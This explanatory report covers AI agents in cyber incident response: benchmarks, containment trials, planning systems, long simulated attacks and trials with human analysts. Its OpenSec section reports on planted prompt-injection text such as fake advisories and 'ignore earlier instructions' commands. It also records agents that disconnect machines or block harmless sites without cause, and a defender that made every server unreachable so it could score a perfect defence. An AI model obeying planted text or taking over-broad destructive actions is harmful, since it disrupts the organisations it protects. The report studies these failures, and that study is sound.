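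*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes recovery actions and another turns them into commands that make each repair and check the result. The system uses a digital twin, an emulated copy of the network. The system's recovery success rate was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than that of the leading general-purpose models it was compared with. The scenarios were different from those in SecRespond, so this result doesn't show how often the plans in SecRespond would work.

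SecRespond doesn't count false positives in its main scores. An agent loses points for inventing a file, but it may lose nothing for treating an administrator's real scheduled task as the attacker's. On a working server, deleting that task could stop backups or interrupt a service.

The researchers also didn't give the ten machines to human responders, so the scores don't show how the agents compare with the people who would otherwise do the work. Future scores will need a check for contamination because the disks and full checklists are now public.

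## Containment while the attack is still under way

In SecRespond, a weak repair plan lowered an agent's score but did no harm, because nobody carried the plans out. An agent that can act during an attack can shut down a working service if it acts on a wrong guess, but the attacker gets further while it keeps investigating. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put models in this position in a simulated attack. The eight models tested by February 2026 disconnected, blocked or reset something they should have left alone in 45% to 97.5% of episodes, although their correct actions outnumbered their wrong ones.

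### The cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake

A delay of a few minutes can matter. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu point out in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* that ransomware may encrypt systems or spread across a network in that time.

Whether to act at the first sign of trouble depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose disconnecting the freight company's file server would cost $20,000 in late deliveries, whether or not there was an intruder, and losing the contracts would cost $200,000. Disconnecting the server is worthwhile if the chance of preventing a theft is above 10%. If the late deliveries would cost $100,000, the chance has to be above 50%. The logs contain neither figure, so someone has to give both to the agent.

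Defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, according to *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A defender has to keep the network working, while an attacker can often break things on it and still succeed. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) reports that the US Army wants agents that can change firewall settings and patch software on their own, along with a master kill switch and an undo function.

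### How OpenSec works

The simulated attack has five stages. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, opens the data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker, but it can choose only from the actions a script allows at each stage.

The defending agent has 15 steps. On each one, it can search the logs, open an email or alert, disconnect a machine, block an internet domain, reset a user's account or submit its final report. The attack advances while the agent works, including while it searches. The machines and logs are simulated, and no real malware runs.

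A program scores containment only on what the agent does. An agent that recommends disconnecting a laptop but doesn't disconnect it gets no credit.

### What counts as a false positive

The false positive rate in OpenSec is the share of episodes in which the agent took at least one wrong containment action. Every episode contains a real attack, so the rate doesn't measure how often a model would act on a false alarm. It also doesn't measure what share of a model's actions were wrong.

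The table shows the published percentages as numbers of episodes out of 40. The last column gives the share of containment actions the agent took after fetching trusted evidence about the target.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong action | Wrong action, as a share of episodes with containment | Average step of first containment | Evidence fetched first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
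| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 98% | 7.8 | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 93% | 9.8 | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 62% | 4.3 | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 | 39.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 10.6 | 26.7% |

A model that takes many actions can make a mistake in most episodes even if most of its actions are right. For example, an agent that took six actions per episode, each with an independent 25% chance of being wrong, would make at least one mistake in 82% of episodes. Roughly 30% of GPT-5.2's actions were wrong (about 0.43 wrong actions for every correct one), compared with about 44% for Opus 4.6 and about 17% for GPT-5.2 Codex, still a high share for an agent that works without supervision.

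Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also mistakenly acted against other things. GPT-5.2 repeatedly disconnected the machine that the attacker moves to in the third stage, and blocked harmless billing and HR websites. Some of the actions OpenSec counts as wrong may be defensible, because disconnecting the attacker's next target might be a sensible precaution in a real incident, whereas blocking the billing site would only stop people from working.

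### Acting early and waiting

GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode, at step 4 on average. In a typical episode, the attacker had used the stolen password by then but hadn't yet moved to another machine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't act until about step 10.6, when the attacker had typically reached the data. In 15 of its 40 episodes, it took no containment action, and the attacker reached the last stage in all 15.

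Sonnet 4.5 had a false positive rate of 45%, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2, but much of the difference comes from those 15 episodes, in which Sonnet 4.5 did nothing and so couldn't take a wrong action. In the 25 episodes where it did act, it made at least one mistake in 18, or 72%.

Neither waiting longer nor looking for evidence first reliably prevented mistakes. GPT-5.2 Codex acted almost as early as GPT-5.2 and had the lowest share of mistakes in the episodes where it acted. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 looked for evidence first most often but made mistakes in the most episodes. A model counts as having looked for evidence if it fetched trusted evidence about its target, even if that evidence gave no cause for suspicion and the model disconnected the machine anyway.

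With only 40 episodes per model, these rates are very uncertain. GPT-5.2's 33 out of 40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 91%, and Sonnet 4.5's 18 out of 40 has one of about 31% to 60%. These intervals don't overlap, so the overall rates probably differ. But in the episodes where Sonnet 4.5 acted, its rate was 18 out of 25, with an interval of about 52% to 86%. That overlaps GPT-5.2's interval, so Sonnet 4.5 may have been no more accurate than GPT-5.2 when it acted.

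The intervals may be too narrow, because the paper lists 20 test scenarios at the standard difficulty level but says the evaluation used 40. If each model went through the same 20 scenarios twice, the episodes were not independent.

### Instructions planted in the evidence

A defending agent has to read material the attacker wrote, such as phishing emails. The attacker can plant instructions in it, perhaps to make the agent shut down a working service. Every OpenSec scenario includes planted text, and OpenSec records a violation when the agent acts on a detail, such as a domain name, found only in that text.

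Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions rarely worked, with violation rates of 0% to 7.5%. Text that resembled ordinary security material, such as a fake advisory, succeeded 15% to 45% of the time. More elaborate planted text, some of it in several languages, succeeded at most 15% of the time.

Newer models were not always safer. Sonnet 4.6 had a violation rate of 42.5% for the realistic text, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 45%. Letting such an agent disconnect machines therefore gives outsiders some influence over which ones it disconnects.

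### What OpenSec's score rewards

A correct containment action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses half a point, up to a cap. The agent loses nothing for failing to contain the attack. Apart from a small charge for each step, an action is therefore worth taking if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.5 > 0, so p > 1/3

The cap makes indiscriminate action even more attractive, because further mistakes eventually stop lowering the score. Of the four models in the original paper, DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest total score and Sonnet 4.5, the most cautious, had the lowest. Barnes deliberately left out a penalty for missed containment to study whether models choose the right targets, and warns against using the total score to decide whether a model is ready for deployment. Training a small Qwen model on this score didn't clearly improve its judgement. After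 training, it acted in 75% of episodes and made at least one mistake in 70%.

The set-up may also have encouraged the models to act. Their instructions listed every containment tool with an example of how to use it. The models were less willing to act in early versions of the simulation, where the evidence had less realistic details about its source. Different instructions or logs might therefore produce quite different rates.

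Barnes based the thresholds for good judgement on how the models behaved, because there were no results from human experts. A human analyst with only 15 steps might also disconnect too much or act too late. Because of the step limit, OpenSec mainly tests judgement under time pressure and can't show whether an agent would lose track of its findings over several hours. The eight models tested don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

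### Predicting what an action will achieve

Some researchers have tried to improve a model's choices by making it predict the result of each action first. Hammar and colleagues took a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have, and trained it further on 68,000 examples of incidents and suitable responses. About 500 examples came from attacks on their own test network, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 generated the rest. When a new incident arrives, the system looks up current information about any software flaws or suspicious addresses in the logs.

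The system tracks progress through six stages: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, strengthening the system and restoring service. It chooses each action as follows:

1. The model proposes three actions.
2. For each one, it simulates three complete recoveries, predicting after every action which stages are finished.
3. The system picks the action with the shortest average simulated recovery.

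This should filter out useless actions, which Hammar and colleagues define as those that don't bring recovery closer. If 40% of proposals were useless, independently of one another, all three would be useless only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). But the benefit disappears if the useless proposals are concentrated in certain incidents. If a model completely misunderstood 40% of incidents, all three of its proposals would be useless in each of them.

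The system must also recognise the useful proposal. Hammar and colleagues prove that it will do so, given enough simulations, if:

δ > 2 × η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the least recovery time that a useful action saves, and η is the largest error in the model's predictions, on a scale from 0 to 2. J and J′ are the longest actual and predicted recovery times. If recovery takes 13 units and a useful action saves one, η must be below about 0.003. The predictions would have to be almost perfect, so the proof offers little reassurance in practice. The method can still work when the condition fails, but only experiments can show that it does.

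### How these systems measure recovery time

Hammar and colleagues tested their system on recorded logs from 25 incidents and five false alarms. Its average recovery time was 13.46, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17.09 for DeepSeek-R1 and 17.28 for o3. The reported improvement of "up to 22%" is relative to o3, and the improvement over Gemini, the best of the other three, is 17%.

These times count actions, not minutes. Each action adds 1, or 2 if it includes unnecessary steps. In the paper's example, assessment and containment take one minute, preserving evidence takes 120, removing the attacker and strengthening the system takes 25, and restoring service takes 5. This recovery takes 151 minutes but would count as 4. A plan that disconnects the infected machine first gets the same score as one that spends two hours copying disks before disconnecting anything.

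Looking ahead seems to account for the system's advantage. Without this step, its average rose to 20.87, which was worse than that of all three larger models. Those models didn't use the same procedure, so the comparison doesn't show that a small specialised model is better than a large one. Gemini with three proposals and simulated recoveries might have done better still.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) added a way to correct the agent's assumptions about the attack. The agent predicts which alerts will follow its action and compares them with the alerts that arrive. If the two differ significantly, GPT-5.2 suggests a different explanation of what the attacker is doing. For example, if the agent assumes that an intruder is only exploring a network, but the next alert reports a connection to a known criminal server, the agent can revise that assumption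 before planning its next action.

The paper reports recovery up to 23% faster than with the same three large models. It again measures recovery time in actions, adding an extra unit for a superfluous one, and assigns a time of 20 to any plan that never achieves full recovery. GPT-5.2 judged the actions, although it was also part of the system under test. Correcting the picture of the attack helped only modestly, perhaps because most plans had about five actions, which gave the situation little time to change. The recovery time doesn't include the roughly 20 minutes it took to produce a five-action plan on one graphics processor.

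### Rehearsing a response in a copy of the network

Newer systems test candidate commands in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network, before choosing which to run. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, tested this approach on a small emulated network under three attacks. One part of their system decides which machine to recover first, and a language model proposes the commands. The system fully recovered the network in about 90% of runs, while four leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each did so in less than 75%. It also carried out its actions 15.1% faster on average, measured in seconds, excluding the time spent planning and testing commands in the twin.

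*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* reports planning time for a network of 33 components. Each cell shows the average planning time and the share of successful recoveries.

| Attacker | Specialised system | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 80 min; 90% | 29 min; 72% | 34 min; 68% | 30 min; 71% |
| Experienced | 103 min; 88% | 71 min; 66% | 83 min; 62% | 74 min; 67% |
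| Expert | 107 min; 86% | 77 min; 59% | 90 min; 55% | 80 min; 60% |

The chosen commands took less than three minutes on average to run in every case, so planning took up almost all of the time. At the freight company, 80 minutes of planning that started with the 03:10 alert would end at 04:30, ten minutes after the thief had finished. The first containment action would come sooner, because the system plans one action at a time. But it recovers one machine completely before starting on the next, so an attacker on a second machine would have longer to work.

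The planning model leaves out that danger, because it assumes that a safe machine stays safe throughout the recovery. That assumption is reasonable if someone has already cut the attacker off, but not if the attack is still spreading. The success rates may also overstate how well the system would do on a real network, because the researchers measured them in the same kind of emulated copy that the system used for rehearsal. A real network may differ from its copy in ways that make a command fail.

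### AI defenders in live exercises

Anthropic says it has entered Claude in student competitions where human attackers adapt to the defence, starting with an eight-hour qualifier in February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) describes a challenge in one regional competition that began with an animation of fish swimming across the command line. A person could stop the animation with a keystroke, but Claude lost track of what it was doing. That was an early model, and a newer one may not have this problem. Kovacs' *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (2026) reports that the November 2026 exercise included AI agents, but for training in offensive operations.

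In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender on two realistic practice networks. The defender had administrator passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start.

On a company network of about 20 machines, the defender slowed the attacker but lost. Without a defender, the attacker took full control of 11 machines in just over four hours. With a defender, it took six machines in about 12 hours. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. Each of its changes was sensible, but it had not considered who could read the logs of its commands. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system and found a new administrator password in those logs.

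On the second network, which had about 15 machines, the defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker never took control of a machine. This is limited evidence of the defender's skill, because the run lasted only seven hours, and the attacker had needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take over the same network when it was undefended. A smaller model, made by the company where several of the researchers work, also lost no machines there, even though it never detected the attacker. The network's strong passwords and limits on login attempts did much to keep the attacker out.

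Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each defender only once on each of these networks, so luck may explain part of the difference. The attacker was also noisier than a careful human would be, which made it easier to detect.

Some of the best defensive scores came from shutting off access. In a separate test on 30 machines, the attacker had to collect hidden markers called flags. It found 20 of the 30 when nobody defended the network. It found none when AI defenders controlled every machine, but the defenders had set firewall rules that made every server unreachable. This still counted as a perfect defence because the scoring measured only the flags. At the freight company, the same approach would protect the contracts but also stop the lorries from running.

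One way to limit such damage is to restrict what the agent can do. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) lets a model request only actions from an approved list, in a fixed format, and a separate program rejects everything else. In 18 trials against a simulated ransomware attack on a small company network, the agents contained the attack 13 times. Four trials failed because the model's output didn't fit the format, and one failed because the model chose not to act. The program can't detect when an approved action, such as blocking a connection, is aimed at the wrong target.

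## Whether length itself is the obstacle: human task time and long attack exercises

Many of the tests that models failed were not very long. OpenSec allows an agent 15 steps, ExCyTIn-Bench 25 turns and the Cyber Defense Benchmark 50 queries, and some agents stopped before using them all. Length could still explain part of the gap, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. The best evidence comes from outside incident response: software tasks that researchers timed people doing, and simulated attacks on company networks. The strongest models now complete long simulated attacks, so length alone doesn't stop them.

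### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. If any error ruins the whole task, its chance of completing n steps is:

P = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate. A short test hardly shows the difference. Over ten steps, the agents in the first two rows score 90% and 99%, but over 100 steps they score 37% and 90%. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, introduces an attack test in *CyScenarioBench* and criticises short security tests for leaving no room for errors to build up or for a strategy to reach a dead end. METR's *Measuring AI Ability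 to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

The argument weakens once an agent can repair its mistakes. If it notices and repairs a share r of them, the formula becomes:

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs half its errors would complete a 100-step task 61% of the time. If it repaired nine in ten errors, it would succeed 90% of the time, the same as an agent that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

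An agent can repair only the errors it notices, though. In ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o's query failed because it used a column name that didn't exist, so it looked up the right one. An agent that never opens a compromised startup file gets no error message. Agents therefore probably repair failed commands often and omissions rarely, and omissions matter most when a responder is looking for persistence mechanisms.

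### Measuring length by human time

Counting steps is unreliable, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of two, four and eight hours is four hours.

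METR then runs each agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates its success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. The same formula can be written as a straight line in the logarithm of time:

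ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = b × (ln h − ln t)

The table uses an invented model with a four-hour horizon and b equal to 1. The middle column shows the predictions of a METR-style curve. The last column shows what would happen if the model had the same chance of a fatal error in every hour's worth of human work, as the compounding argument assumes.

| Human time | Fitted curve | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
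| 30 minutes | 89% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |

This model would still fail one in five of the tasks that take a person an hour, so its 80% time horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

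METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, suggest that random slips are only part of the problem, because its failures depended heavily on the task, even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶).

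Human task time is also an uneven guide to how hard a task is for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

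### How long the horizons are now

According to METR (2026), the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, growing roughly sevenfold a year. But only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set take people eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the tasks had become too easy to measure the strongest models.

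Time horizon estimates also depend on the details of the method. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more robust than any single model's horizon.

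Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

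Horizons on everyday work may be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the leading models had a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours in September, at 80% success. Such estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for the same models on work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's equivalent. Naam derived the METR-style figures from a broader index of model capability rather than measuring them directly. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil, an objection that Naam discusses. Even so, a difference this large suggests that a model with a 20-hour horizon on tidy tasks may not be able to run a 20-hour investigation.

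### Whether defensive work is included

METR's description of its tasks includes cybersecurity but doesn't separate attack from defence. All the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check most of the results. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, and describes most of them as machine learning jobs and capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to obtain a hidden piece of text. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. An incident with no set question would be hard to include, because the testers would need an automatic way to recognise a complete answer.

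METR also defines a long task narrowly, as something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could share the work, and it treats a search for a few facts in ten million words the same way.

An investigation includes some searches that can run independently and others that must run in sequence. At the freight company, a separate agent could check each machine for unfamiliar scheduled tasks, and none of the agents would need a long memory. Tracing the intruder from the file server to the bookkeeper's computer and then to the foreign login has to be done in order, because each search depends on the result of the previous one. If an agent misses a scheduled task because it never checked that machine,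 the problem is poor coverage, and a longer time horizon might not help.

### Long attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI figures reported by The Decoder. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A month later, a newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

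AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. The table shows how often models completed each one.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
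| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Each attempt on the first two ranges had a budget of 100 million tokens. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that performance was still rising at that limit, so some attempts may have failed because of the token limit.

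If the steps were independent and the model never recovered from an error, it would need to succeed at each step 98.4% of the time to complete The Last Ones in 60% of attempts, and 96.3% of the time to complete it in 30%. A small improvement on each step could therefore explain why the newer version's success rate doubled, but ten attempts per version are too few to rule out luck.

The Zero Energy results are stronger evidence. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI didn't plant a way in, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI.

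AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but they rule out the idea that models almost always fail at some point in a long series of actions.

Other strong models still have trouble with the longest attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. They did about equally well, but neither completed the institute's hardest range.

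GPT-5.5 is one of the few models tested on both attack and response. It completed the 20-hour attack in three of ten attempts. In SecRespond, it didn't find and fully repair everything on any of the ten machines, even though each was a much smaller job than a whole network. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.5 had a budget of 100 million tokens for each attack, while its SecRespond runs cost an average of only $4.79 per compromised machine. More effort might have improved its repair plans, although spending and results were only loosely related in SecRespond.

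### Short and long attacks compared

Irregular tests the same models on short and long attack tasks. Its long test, CyScenarioBench, consists of private scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model has to choose between paths, keep track of the access it has gained and recover when something fails. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, or simulated employees who may become suspicious.

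The table shows average success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation carried out with OpenAI. The first three rows are short tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results look like the effect of the risk of failure compounding across stages. A chain of eight stages, each with an 85% chance of success, would succeed 27% of the time. Compounding could also explain why performance doubled on the long scenarios when the improvements on short tasks were fairly small.

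GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to explain this way, because a model that completes every stage also completes the chain. It may still make errors too rare to show up in the short suite, which has only 22 challenges. Or the long scenarios may need skills that the short ones don't test, such as choosing a path and recognising a dead end. Irregular concedes that its tools for measuring how errors accumulate are still coarse, so the scores can't separate these explanations.

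GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, and its average success rate on those nine was about 66%. In an earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of 11 at least once.

A model can also fail long attacks because its harness doesn't help it keep track of the network. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a test on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Claude Sonnet 4 reached an important target on only 3 of them with the best earlier harness, but on 37 with a new one. The new harness let the model plan in broad actions while other software carried them out and kept a record of the network. When the researchers removed the record-keeping and similar services, the number of successes on ten representative networks fell from between six and nine to between one and five. Much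 of the apparent limit on how long the model could work therefore came from the software around it.

### One way in, but many traces to find

Zero Energy was open-ended in that nobody gave the models a route, but they had a definite goal and could tell whether an action had brought them closer to it. Yan explains that many attack tests also have an automatic grader that responds as soon as the agent submits an answer. At the freight company, the thief knew at 02:40 that the administrator's password worked because a session opened on the file server. A responder who overlooks the scheduled task gets no such signal and may learn of the mistake only when the attacker's connection reopens the next night.

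The attacker also needs only one route that works. Suppose a network has five possible routes, and an attacker has an independent 30% chance of succeeding with each. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Now suppose the attacker has left ten traces and a responder has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

In this invented case, the responder is three times as reliable as the attacker on each attempt but less than half as likely to succeed overall. Testers define success with the same difference. In the test on 40 networks, an attack counted as successful if the agent captured at least one important target. A responder who found only one of several compromised machines would still have most of the work to do.

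The attacker's advantage is smaller on a defended network, where each failed attempt may set off an alert. It also depends on the stage of the response, since defenders need to find far fewer traces to recognise a break-in than to remove the attacker.

Training may also contribute to the difference. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, has worked well in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. A program can easily check whether an attacker has reached a target, so developers can score many practice attacks. To score practice investigations, they would first have to stage the break-ins and list what a responder should find.

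## Trials with human analysts and records from working security teams

In a working security operations centre, an analyst often checks an AI system's output before the team relies on it. Randomised trials have found that analysts with AI are faster, and usually more accurate, on tasks that take minutes. None of these trials tested long investigations without a set question. When the AI in a Microsoft trial labelled malicious emails harmless, analysts using it missed 46% of them, while analysts without AI missed 17% of comparable emails.

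### Trials on set tasks

Microsoft began testing Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff, before most of the models in this field existed. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave half of the participants the assistant. All participants then summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote an incident report and worked through a guided response. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes one trial with 147 experienced professionals. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* reports large improvements in speed and accuracy. But Microsoft was testing its own product, and participants started with an incident that someone else had identified.

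The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran a similar trial in July and August 2025 with Dropzone AI, whose product it tested. The Alliance randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts with or without the product. One alert concerned Amazon cloud storage and the other concerned Microsoft Entra, which manages logins. *Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) reports that participants with AI finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster, and that their accuracy was 22–29% higher.

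These tasks resembled an investigation more than Microsoft's did, but they had a clear starting point. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the report as focusing on alerts where a person has to validate a malicious finding. The trial therefore provides little evidence about attacks that the AI wrongly dismisses.

The Alliance also found that participants without AI wrote reports with 27% less detail on the second alert, while those with AI wrote as much as before or slightly more. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* connects this to tiredness, but two alerts are much less than a shift's work. People with an AI-written investigation in front of them can also produce a detailed report with little effort, so the length of a report is weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone investigated.

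In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, incident summaries written by a model alone left out important details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%. Participants preferred summaries written by people 61% of the time. When a person and a model wrote the summary together, participants preferred the result to a human-only summary by 77% to 11%.

### The trial behind the "three times" claim

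*ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security site in October 2026, reports that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts without the advice. The figure probably comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), whose results give a ratio of 2.7.

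Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails as malicious or harmless, using screenshots, the email's text and its attachments. Bono paid them more for being fast and accurate, and randomly divided them into three groups:

- 52 analysts worked without AI, on emails in random order.
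- 56 analysts saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue.
- 59 analysts got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an AI was involved.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes for it. To make it appear to clear a malicious email, he replaced the agent's explanation with one written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a real one. Every queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged.

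| The email and the agent's verdict | What the analyst did | With the agent's verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged | Caught it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, cleared | Cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Wrongly called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Missed it | 46% | 17% |

The differences were statistically significant only for emails that the agent had cleared. Analysts seem to have checked its warnings themselves but relied on it when it labeled an email harmless.

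The exact ratio is uncertain because each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email. The percentages correspond to about 26 misses among 56 analysts and 9 among 52, so the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.4 and 5.2. It could also be lower for the agent's real mistakes, because the emails it wrongly clears in practice may also fool more people working without AI. Bono's invented mistakes involved emails that the agent had correctly identified as malicious.

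The analysts had some reason to rely on the agent, because Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. In each queue, analysts who saw its verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms on the 19 emails it correctly cleared, but missed 0.29 more attacks on the one it wrongly cleared. If we ignore the smaller differences, the trade is worthwhile unless a missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms, which a successful phishing email can easily do.

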